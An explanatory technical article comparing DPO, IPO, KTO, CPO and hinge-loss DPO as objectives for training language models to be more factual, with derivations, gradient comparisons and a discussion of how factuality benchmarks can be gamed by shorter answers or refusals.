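# DPO, IPO, KTO, CPO and hinge-loss objectives compared on factual accuracy: over-fitting and generalisation

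## Training a model to be more factual with pairs of answers

Large language models write fluent text that sometimes contains false statements. One remedy is to train them further on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one more accurate than the other, so that the more accurate answer becomes more probable relative to the less accurate one. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Related methods include Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a version of DPO with a hinge loss, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label on each answer. Each method is a training objective, a formula that reduces the model's current behaviour on the data to a single number, which training tries to lower. Such training usually aims to make a model more helpful or polite, but here it aims to improve factuality,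 which is how far the model's statements agree with the facts on a named test.

### Log-probabilities, fine-tuning and pairs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. These products become tiny very quickly, so researchers add logarithms instead:

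log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, y₁, y₂ and so on are its tokens, and π is the model. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of −2.30 nats (natural-logarithm units). A 200-token biography that averages −0.5 nats per token has a log-probability of −100. Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so long answers tend to have lower totals than short ones, whether or not they are true.

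Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers by next-token prediction, which raises the log-probability of those answers. It contains no examples of what to avoid, and its loss is also a poor measure of factuality. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this second problem with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always writes "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but it incurs a very high loss if the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, incurs a much lower loss.

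A preference pair supplies the missing comparison. It consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

### What "reward-free" means

The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) divides into three phases. Developers first run SFT. They then sample pairs of answers from the resulting model, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a single score r. The fit usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. In the last phase, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm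 trains the language model to raise the average score. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted on.

DPO, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, removes the need for a separate reward model. The best possible language model for the penalised objective in the last phase has a known mathematical form, and rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of the language model itself. The reward of an answer is then β times the change in its log-probability from the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt, so developers can fit the language model directly to the pairs with a simple classification loss. The coefficient β sets how strongly training holds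 the model to the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the older method keeps four models in memory during training, while DPO keeps two. The older method also generates new answers during training, while standard DPO uses a fixed set.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, call DPO, IPO, KTO, CPO and hinge-loss DPO "reward-free", meaning that they involve no trained reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. Yuan and colleagues' experiment still used scores. An automatic fact-checker scored every biography, and those scores were used to select the chosen answer in each pair. DPO also contains a kind of reward, the β-scaled change in log-probability, which Rafailov and colleagues call implicit.

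The preference labels carry all the information about truth that training adds. If they reflect something other than accuracy, the model learns that instead. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that standard DPO raised the hallucination rate of Qwen2-7B, a small open model, from 0.182 to 0.238, and attributes the increase to preferences that reward fluent, confident answers whether or not they are correct.

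### The recipe of Tian and colleagues

Tian and colleagues showed how to make pairs that do track facts, without human labellers. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Sample several answers to each prompt at temperature 1.0, that is, at the model's own unmodified probabilities. They took ten short biographies for each of 296 well-known people and, in a separate experiment, six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions.
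2. Have another model, GPT-3.5, split every answer into atomic claims such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
3. Score the claims. The reference-based variant, FactTune-FS, checks each one against Wikipedia. The variant without a reference text, FactTune-MC, turns each claim into a question, samples 20 replies from the model, and takes the share that fall into the most common answer as the model's confidence. An answer's score is the average over its claims.
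4. Pair every answer with every other answer to the same prompt, mark the higher-scoring one as chosen, and drop ties. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs.
5. Run SFT on all the sampled answers, then DPO on the pairs.

The scoring happens only in training. Afterwards the model writes its answers in the normal way, with no access to Wikipedia.

Tian and colleagues tested the result on 59 people and 50 medical conditions kept out of training. The table gives average counts per answer for Llama-2-7B. "Chat" is the version Meta had already tuned on human preferences.

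| Llama-2-7B | Biographies: correct | wrong | share correct | Medical: correct | wrong | share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
| Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63 | 5.50 | 63.6% |
| FactTune-FS | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |
| FactTune-MC | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4% |

FactTune-FS cut the error rate by 58% on biographies and by 40% on medical questions compared with Chat. Its biographies contained about two fewer correct facts than Chat's but five more than the SFT model's. Applying the recipe to the Chat model itself produced a smaller gain on biographies, from 74.8% to 83.1%.

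The same scorer had labelled the pairs and graded the test, so the model may have learned to raise its score without becoming more accurate. Tian and colleagues hired people to check a sample of the Llama-1 answers. On biographies, human-rated accuracy rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, about as much as the automatic score did. On medical questions, it rose by 18 percentage points while the automatic score rose by 27, so the gain was real but the automatic score overstated it. The training also had an unintended effect on style. GPT-4 judged the FactTune-FS answers less conversational than the SFT model's on 77.5% of the Llama-1 questions.

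These results were for 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five later methods, including one that used DPO and one that used KTO, and none reproduced in full. The DPO method, FLAME, again raised biography scores, this time above the published figure, but did not do so without reducing helpfulness, as originally claimed. Amatya and colleagues then used all five methods to train the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ran four common tests. They found no significant improvement over the original model, apart from two cases in the long-form tests. They did not rerun Tian and colleagues' experiment, so the 2023 results remain valid for that setting, but they are weak grounds for expecting the same gain from a newer model.

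### Four ways to measure factuality

**FActScore.** FactTune-FS uses the scorer from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). It splits an answer into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each, and computes the percentage that a chosen knowledge source supports, usually Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues score atomic facts instead of whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in their data mixed supported and unsupported facts. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic estimator whose best variants come within 2 points of the human score. That accuracy applies to averages over many answers, and they warn that individual judgements are less reliable. This matters for training because a preference pair may rest on a difference of one claim between two biographies.

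FActScore measures precision, the share of facts in an answer that are supported, and ignores recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes. Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 facts, of which Wikipedia supports 14, for a score of 70%. If it writes 10 facts after training and gets 9 right, the score rises to 90%, with five fewer errors but also five fewer correct facts. Vague claims can have the same effect, since "appeared in several films" is hard to get wrong. On Llama-1 biographies, FactTune-MC raised the share of correct facts from 56.8% to 78.3%, while correct facts per answer fell from 13.78 to 10.59 and wrong ones from 12.16 to 2.94. Many readers would accept losing some correct facts to avoid that many errors, but the percentage alone doesn't show the loss. A model can also raise its score by declining to answer about obscure people, because refusals are left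 out of the average. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts alongside the score.

Factuality pairs can also teach a model to prefer short answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, observe that removing false statements shortens an answer, so the chosen answer in a pair is often the shorter one, and DPO can teach the model to be brief instead of accurate. They kept only pairs in which the two answers differed in length by at most 10%. A reward that combines precision and detail can also favour irrelevant facts. One early model they trained on such a reward answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. Amatya and colleagues found that filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every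 method that wrote long answers.

Short-answer tests ask for a name, a number or a phrase and compare it with a reference answer. They measure what a model can recall without search tools. Good tests make guessing harder; *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, excludes yes-or-no questions. It also uses only facts that do not change or that the question ties to a date. Reference answers can be wrong, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) aimed to correct such errors in OpenAI's widely used SimpleQA. Refusals can also distort scores. Amatya and colleagues tested a released model whose SimpleQA score rose from 2.00 to 5.71, largely because it declined most of the questions and the metric left refusals out. Short-answer tests also miss errors that build up over a long answer. Min and colleagues found markedly lower precision in the later parts of biographies.

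**False-premise questions** contain a mistake that the model should point out. Yuan and colleagues give the example of asking why Albert Einstein received the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when his was the 1921 prize. If a test holds only such questions, a model that disputes everything gets full marks, so control questions with true premises are needed to detect this. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, used both kinds. They found that switching on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen 3 8B raised its accuracy on false claims from 54.7% to 67.2% but lowered it on true ones from 76.8% to 69.8%, so some of the apparent gain came from a greater readiness to disagree. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models hold back when they should, also includes questions they ought to answer.

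*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. In the original version, the model writes an answer and people judge whether it is truthful. "No comment" counts as truthful, so they score informativeness separately. Most later studies use the cheaper multiple-choice form, which in its original design compares the log-probabilities the model assigns to the listed true and false answers. A model can therefore improve on this form without writing better answers.

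The wording of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice options can also give away the answer. Turner and Kurzeja's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% with the question hidden. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) introduced a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. It reported that models scored much the same on both versions, which suggests that few had exploited the flaw. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) could still sort the new version's answers into true and false with 68.9% accuracy, against 50% for chance, using six surface features such as length, hedging and negation. According to their project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Some of this difference is natural, since "no" is often the right reply to a misconception. But preference training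 that makes a model more inclined to hedge or deny could raise its score without improving its knowledge.

### In-domain and out-of-domain

Tian and colleagues tested their model on biographies of people who were new to it, but the task was the one it had trained on. Questions of the same kind as the training prompts are called in-domain, and all others are out-of-domain. In Yuan and colleagues' illustration, if a developer trains a model to write a more accurate biography of Tom Cruise, a biography of Tom Hanks is in-domain and questions about the Panama Canal are out-of-domain.

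The kind of question depends on the form of the answer as well as the subject. "What languages did Mila Kunis speak as a child?" is about a film star, as many training biographies are, but Yuan and colleagues count it as out-of-domain because it calls for a few words rather than paragraphs. They also count open-ended requests about companies and false-premise questions about famous people as out-of-domain. Researchers often train on biographies because the statements are specific and easy to check against Wikipedia, which covers people well. Users ask about far more than biographies, so Yuan and colleagues consider testing only on the training task impractical for real applications.

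## DPO, hinge loss and IPO: three losses on the same margin

DPO, its hinge-loss version and IPO all reduce a preference pair to a single number, the margin, and differ only in the loss they assign to it. The margin measures how far training has shifted the balance between the two answers:

m = [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)] − [log π_ref(y⁺ | x) − log π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ is the rejected answer, π is the model in training and π_ref is the frozen reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen biography a log-probability of −104 nats and the rejected one −100. After some training, the model gives them −101 and −107. The chosen biography was 4 nats behind and is now 6 nats ahead, so the margin is 10 nats. Its odds against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but over 200 tokens this is only 0.05 nats per token, a shift of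 about 5% in each token's relative probability. Training normally starts from the reference model, so every margin starts at zero.

| Objective | Loss for one pair | Where the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−βm)) | nowhere; it keeps falling as m grows |
| Hinge-loss DPO | max(0, 1 − βm) | at every margin from 1/β upwards |
| IPO | (m − 1/(2τ))² | at exactly 1/(2τ) |

### Deriving the DPO loss

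Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective of the older reinforcement learning method. For a reward function r, the best model maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E is over prompts x and answers y that the model itself generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over those answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and positive otherwise.

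For each prompt, this objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

To get the best model, π*, we therefore multiply the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of that response's reward over β, then divide by Z(x), the sum of all these products, so that the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, we divide the objective by β and rearrange it to get log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π equals π*. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, gives the full proof.

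A simple example shows what β does. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The best model gives the better answer a probability of 73% when β = 1 and 99.995% when β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. Solving the equation for the reward isolates the problem:

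r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between the two rewards, in which the last term cancels and leaves βm, where m is the margin. The probability that the chosen answer wins is then σ(βm). Fitting the pairs by maximum likelihood minimises the DPO loss, −log σ(βm), which equals log(1 + exp(−βm)).

The substitution loses little generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a language model can express any reward function in this way, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Such a term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model. Azar and colleagues show that the link to the original objective also holds when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, provided that some finite reward function fits the data best. No finite reward function fits best if one answer wins every recorded comparison,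 and they begin their argument that DPO over-fits with this case.

The gradient has two parts, a direction and a weight. The direction raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight, βσ(−βm), is large for pairs with a low or negative margin m and small for pairs with a high one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

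### Replacing the logistic curve with a hinge

The last step of the derivation is ordinary binary classification, in which the difference in reward predicts which answer won. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that many other losses exist for this task. Any convex function f that slopes downwards at zero can replace the logistic loss, giving the loss f(βm). The paper proves that the model that minimises this loss is also optimal under the penalised objective, for a reward function fitted with the same f. DPO corresponds to logistic regression, and the hinge loss to the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by a fixed distance and ignores examples already beyond it.

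With β = 0.1, a pair contributes to hinge-loss training until its margin reaches 10 nats. After that, it contributes nothing unless training on other pairs lowers the margin below 10 again.

### Deriving IPO

Azar and colleagues change an earlier step. Their general objective replaces the reward with a function Ψ of the probability that one answer beats another:

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′ | x))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

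Here y comes from the model being trained, y′ comes from the source of the dataset's answers, and p(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that a rater prefers y. If Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this objective has the same solution as DPO. This Ψ gives much more weight to improvements near certainty. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to Ψ, while raising it from 89% to 99% adds 2.50. IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, so both improvements add 0.10. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the result as the older method's objective with the reward set to an answer's average chance of winning.

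The exact solution from the DPO derivation also applies to this new reward. Under the best model, the margin between two answers equals the difference in their average chances of winning, divided by τ. Chances lie between 0 and 1, so no margin can exceed 1/τ.

Developers do not know these chances, only which answer won each recorded comparison. Azar and colleagues show that replacing the unknown difference with the recorded result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, does not change the solution as long as every pair counts in both orders. A pair contributes (m − 1/τ)² with the winner first and m² with the loser first. These average to (m − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant, so the target is halfway between 0 and 1/τ.

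A two-answer example from the same paper confirms the figure. Suppose the first answer always beats the second and the dataset draws both equally often. Against a random opponent, the first answer wins 75% of the time, because half of its opponents are copies of itself, which it beats half the time. The second wins 25% of the time, so the difference is 0.5 and the best margin is 0.5/τ. If both answers start out equally likely, IPO raises the first answer's probability to 99.3% at τ = 0.1, where the margin is 5 nats, and to 62% at τ = 1.

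Published versions of this loss use different scales, so reported settings are easy to misread. Azar and colleagues multiply the square by τ, while *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) omits the factor, but this difference does not change the target margin. Tang and colleagues write (βm − 1)², which is smallest at m = 1/β, and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes (βm − 1/2)², which is smallest at m = 1/(2β). A coefficient of 0.1 therefore means a target of 10 nats in Tang and colleagues' version and 5 nats in the others.

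### How hard each loss pushes

The table gives each loss's push on a pair, which is how much the loss falls per nat of increase in the margin. A positive push raises the margin and a negative one lowers it. The figures are calculated from the formulas with β = τ = 0.1.

| Margin (nats) | DPO | Hinge-loss DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0 | −10 |
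| 50 | 0.0007 | 0 | −90 |

DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so more training on the same pairs keeps widening the margins. The hinge loss has a constant gradient until the margin reaches 10 nats, and zero gradient after that. IPO's gradient shrinks steadily to zero at 5 nats and then changes sign, so training reduces any margin larger than that.

At the start of training, every margin is zero, so each loss gives every pair in a batch equal weight, and the three gradients point in the same direction. They differ only in size, by a factor of 200 between DPO and IPO.

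Most of that factor disappears in practice. The widely used open-source training library TRL implements all three losses in one tool. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation for version 0.9.4, the tool used the AdamW optimiser by default and scaled down any gradient whose overall size exceeded 1. AdamW divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's recent gradient size, so multiplying a loss by a constant hardly changes the steps. Comparing raw gradients would therefore greatly exaggerate how much faster IPO moves the model. The factor of τ in Azar and colleagues' version makes little difference for the same reason.

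The optimiser cannot cancel differences in how a loss weights pairs in the same batch. If a batch has two pairs, one with a margin of 0 and the other with a margin of 10, DPO puts 65% of the weight on the first and 35% on the second, while the hinge loss puts all of it on the first. IPO raises the first margin and lowers the second with equal force. If all the margins grow together, all of DPO's weights shrink together. AdamW can partly make up for this by rescaling the smaller gradients, but it cannot restore a gradient that is exactly zero.

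The same coefficient can also restrain the margin more in one loss than in another. Tang and colleagues approximate each loss near a margin of zero by a linear term, which rewards a larger margin, and a squared term, which penalises any margin away from zero. For DPO, their sum is lowest at a margin of 2/β, or 20 nats at β = 0.1. IPO has the same target at τ = 0.025 in Azar and colleagues' notation. DPO at β = 0.1 therefore initially resembles IPO at τ = 0.025, which is much looser than IPO at τ = 0.1. The approximation holds only for small margins, and it does not suit the hinge loss, which has no curvature at zero and a sharp corner at 1/β.

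Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with six such losses over a range of β and scored the summaries with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. In their scaling, the squared loss did best at a β of about 1, while most of the others did best at about 10. The best scores were similar across losses and occurred at similar distances from the reference model. Comparing DPO and IPO at the same β can therefore reflect the choice of β more than the choice of loss.

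### What the margin leaves undetermined

The margin is a difference of differences, so different changes in probability can produce the same value. The chosen answer's log-probability may have risen by 5 nats while the rejected answer's stayed the same, or the chosen answer's may have fallen by 5 nats and the rejected answer's by 10. All three losses are the same in both cases. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises this objection against DPO and IPO, since both control the ratio between the answers but do not keep either answer's probability close to its starting value. In factuality training, the loss can therefore fall while an accurate biography becomes less likely.

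A large margin also does not guarantee that the model ranks the pair correctly. Suppose the reference model makes the chosen answer 8 nats less probable than the rejected one. With τ = 0.1, IPO reaches zero loss at a margin of 5, when the chosen answer is still 3 nats behind. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that, in general, a perfect IPO fit leaves the ranking wrong if the chosen answer starts more than 1/(2τ) behind. In the same example, hinge-loss DPO with β = 0.1 would keep widening the margin until it reached 10, which would put the chosen answer 2 nats ahead. Long answers can easily start several nats apart, because one extra sentence may lower an answer's log-probability by that much.

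The losses constrain answers outside the dataset even less. Azar and colleagues give a case with three possible answers, of which the pairs contain only two. Infinitely many models then minimise the IPO loss, because nothing fixes the probability of the third answer. Almost every answer a language model could give is likewise missing from the pairs. How the probabilities of those answers change depends on how updates to the shared parameters, made to fit the pairs, affect other text.

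This also limits what β and τ can do. The KL penalty in the original objective applies to answers the model currently writes, so drift in any of them would increase it. Tang and colleagues show that the losses in this family instead restrain the model on the answers in the dataset. In their summarisation runs, the two restraints moved together while the model stayed close to the reference, but the link weakened when β was small and the model drifted far from it. A model with modest margins on its training biographies can therefore still have changed considerably in what it writes elsewhere.

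### Three methods that go by "hinge"

The word "hinge" covers methods that differ in more than the shape of the loss. The earliest of them is SLiC-HF, short for Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback, from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*. Its loss is

max(0, δ − log π(y⁺ | x) + log π(y⁻ | x)) − λ log π(y_sft | x)

This formula has no reference model, which saves the memory that a second copy of the model would need. The hinge term is zero once the chosen answer is δ nats more probable than the rejected one, and Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1. The other term, weighted by λ, is ordinary SFT on an example answer y_sft and is meant to keep the model close to where it started.

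Without a reference model, a pair's starting point matters much more. If the chosen answer starts 4 nats ahead, the hinge term is already zero and the pair contributes no gradient. If it starts 4 nats behind, training has to shift the difference by 5 nats. Hinge-loss DPO with β = 0.1 requires a shift of 10 nats in both cases. SLiC-HF would get no gradient from many factuality pairs, because the chosen answer is often shorter and therefore tends to start ahead.

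Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using general human preferences between summaries, and asked raters whether the results were factual. Raters judged 96.6% of the SLiC-HF summaries factual, compared with 94.9% of the SFT model's. With 100 posts and three raters for each, the difference is about five ratings, too few to show that the loss improved factuality.

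Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, put the reference model back. Their "hinge-norm" loss is the hinge-loss DPO defined above, with a coefficient of 0.05, so a pair stops contributing at 20 nats. But the method they named RSO, after the paper's title, is mainly a way of producing new pairs:

1. Train an 11-billion-parameter ranking model on human preferences.
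2. Sample 64 answers to each prompt from the SFT model.
3. Keep eight of them by a random procedure that favours high scores. A candidate whose score is s below the best remaining one survives a draw with probability exp(−s/0.5), which is 37% for a gap of half a point and 14% for a full point.
4. Pair the survivors, let the ranking model pick the winner of each pair, and train on the results with either the logistic or the hinge loss.

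This selection imitates sampling from the best model under the penalised objective, which in theory is the right source for the pairs. RSO is not reward-free, because the selection depends on a trained ranking model.

Liu and colleagues tested the losses and the sources of pairs separately. The table shows how often a large language model preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's example answer.

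| Loss | Reddit summaries: human-labelled pairs | Reddit summaries: RSO pairs | Dialogue: human-labelled pairs | Dialogue: RSO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 67.7% | 71.9% | 24.0% | 41.0% |
| Hinge with reference model | 66.6% | 70.8% | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Hinge without reference model | 60.5% | 69.3% | 15.7% | 32.6% |

Switching from the logistic loss to the hinge loss with a reference model lowered scores by between 1 and 2.4 percentage points. For both losses, switching to RSO pairs raised scores by about 4 points on summaries and about 16 on dialogue. Human raters also preferred the models trained on RSO pairs but showed no clear preference between the two losses. Removing the reference model lowered scores more than switching from logistic to hinge did, especially on the human-labelled pairs.

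Factuality studies generally keep DPO's margin, data and reference model and replace only the logistic loss with the hinge loss. In TRL this is a single setting, and Hugging Face describes β there as the reciprocal of the margin at which the loss reaches zero, which agrees with the formula above. Some studies call this version RSO even though they don't use RSO's sampling. Their results are evidence about the hinge loss, whereas the gains that Liu and colleagues reported for RSO came mostly from the sampling.

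### IPO averaged over tokens

Common software has also changed IPO, and the change matters more for long answers. The TRL 0.9.4 documentation describes the IPO loss, unlike DPO's, as averaged over the tokens of each answer. It attributes the averaging to the IPO paper, but in that paper Azar and colleagues define the loss on the summed log-probability of the whole answer, with no averaging.

With τ = 0.1, the target is still 5 nats, but now per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, that is a total margin of 500 nats, a hundred times the original target. Hugging Face describes β as the reciprocal of the gap, which, taken literally, would make the target 10 nats per token, or 1,000 in total.

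A margin of 500 nats is hard to reach without making the rejected answer very improbable. Suppose both answers are 100 tokens long and start at an average of −0.5 nats per token. The chosen answer can gain at most 0.5 per token, because no probability can exceed 1, so the rejected one has to fall by the other 4.5, to an average of −5. The model then gives a typical token in the rejected answer a probability of about 1 in 150, even though the answer may be a fluent biography with one or two mistakes.

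Long before that point, the averaged loss gives very different pushes from those in the IPO column of the table. For 100-token answers, its push per nat of total margin is 0.100 at a margin of 0, 0.099 at 5, 0.098 at 10 and 0.090 at 50. This is nearly constant, as it would be for a hinge loss whose corner is far beyond these margins. The pull back towards the reference model, which distinguishes IPO, may never act. At a margin of 50 nats, DPO's push has almost gone while averaged IPO keeps 90% of its initial push, so at this setting it restrains the model less than DPO does. Restoring the original target for answers of this length would require τ = 10 instead of 0.1.

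Averaging also gives more weight to each token in a shorter answer. If the chosen answer has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 200, each token of the chosen answer counts four times as much as each token of the rejected one. The derivation from the penalised objective doesn't justify this weighting, because it uses the probabilities of whole answers.

The IPO entry in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation for the development version, dating from when the stable release was 1.10.0, no longer mentions averaging, so it is unclear whether the code still averages. A published IPO result with τ = 0.1 could therefore come from a loss with a target of 5 nats or one with a target of several hundred, and τ alone is not enough to tell which.

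## KTO and CPO: training without pairs or without a reference model

DPO, hinge-loss DPO and IPO need two answers to each prompt and a frozen reference model. KTO also uses a reference model, but it trains on single answers, each labelled good or bad. CPO trains on pairs of answers without a reference model.

### The KTO loss

For an answer y to a prompt x, the loss that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO* starts from the log-ratio:

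r = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

This is the number of nats that training has added to the answer's log-probability. DPO's margin is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. KTO instead compares each log-ratio with a reference point, z:

- loss for a desirable answer: λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z))]
- loss for an undesirable answer: λ_U [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

The loss falls as r rises above z for a desirable answer, and as r drops below z for an undesirable one. The weights λ_D and λ_U both default to 1.

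In theory, z is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the answers the model currently writes. Generating new answers at every step would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z from the training batch. They pair each prompt with the answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and set z to zero if the average is negative. If three mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 2, −1 and 2, then z is 1 for every answer in the batch. They avoid matched pairs because people often picked those answers for being unusually good or bad, which gives them extreme log-ratios. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased.

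In the DPO example, training raised the good biography's log-probability from −104 to −101 nats, so r = 3, and lowered the bad one's from −100 to −107, so r = −7. With z = 1 and β = 0.1, the KTO loss is 1 − σ(0.2) = 0.45 for the good biography and 1 − σ(0.8) = 0.31 for the bad one. Both losses were 0.5 before training.

Neither calculation uses the other biography, so a developer can use a fact-checker's verdict on one biography without finding a better or worse one to pair with it. DPO needs a second answer to the same prompt to cancel the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. KTO compares each answer's reward with z instead.

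If training makes biographical prose more probable in general, the mismatched log-ratios rise, which raises the reference point z, and the loss hardly falls. To lower the loss, the model has to raise the log-ratios of good answers more than those of text in general. But KTO treats z as a constant when computing gradients, to keep training stable, so the gradients don't directly lower z.

### What KTO takes from prospect theory

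KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. In the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, they become less sensitive as the amounts grow, and losses weigh more than equal gains. With the median values they measured, a $100 gain has a subjective value of 100^0.88, or about 58, and a $100 loss has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88, or about −129.

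KTO keeps the reference point and the declining sensitivity but replaces the power curve with the logistic function, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The two weights, λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones, replace the factor of 2.25, but at their default values KTO has no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues even recommend giving the desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With 100 good answers and 1,000 bad ones, if λ_U is 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. They suggest the opposite balance for tasks such as preventing toxicity, where avoiding bad answers matters more. Reducing false statements may be a similar task, but they did not test that.

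"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" concedes that people almost certainly do not value text as they value money. KTO's formula comes from prospect theory, but that is not evidence that it suits factuality.

The separate weights help when labels are unbalanced. *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, cites robustness to this imbalance as an advantage.

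Developers who already have preference pairs can use them for KTO by labelling every chosen answer good and every rejected answer bad, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call a naive assumption. Under Tian and colleagues' recipe, for example, ten biographies with different scores make 45 pairs, or 90 labelled examples. The best biography is labelled good nine times, while the fifth-best is labelled good five times and bad four times. If good and bad labels have equal weight, opposite labels on the same answer cancel, so the fifth-best gets one-ninth of the upward push that the best one gets at the same log-ratio.

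### Why KTO ignores some answers

The logistic curve is nearly flat at both ends, so KTO gets almost no gradient from an answer whose log-ratio is far from z in either direction. The table shows the size of the gradient for a desirable answer, per nat of r, with β = 0.1, alongside DPO's at a margin of the same size.

| r − z for KTO, margin for DPO (nats) | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.0007 | 0.099 |
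| −20 | 0.010 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

DPO and KTO both hardly update the model on training examples it already gets right. They differ on examples it gets badly wrong, where DPO makes its largest updates and KTO makes very small ones.

This helps when the label is wrong. Suppose a fact-checker mistakenly approves a biography full of invented awards, while most other labels train the model to avoid such claims. Training on the other answers makes this biography less probable, so its log-ratio falls. KTO's push to raise it then gradually fades, whereas DPO's would grow stronger. The protection takes time to develop because every log-ratio starts at zero, where KTO pushes equally hard on right and wrong labels.

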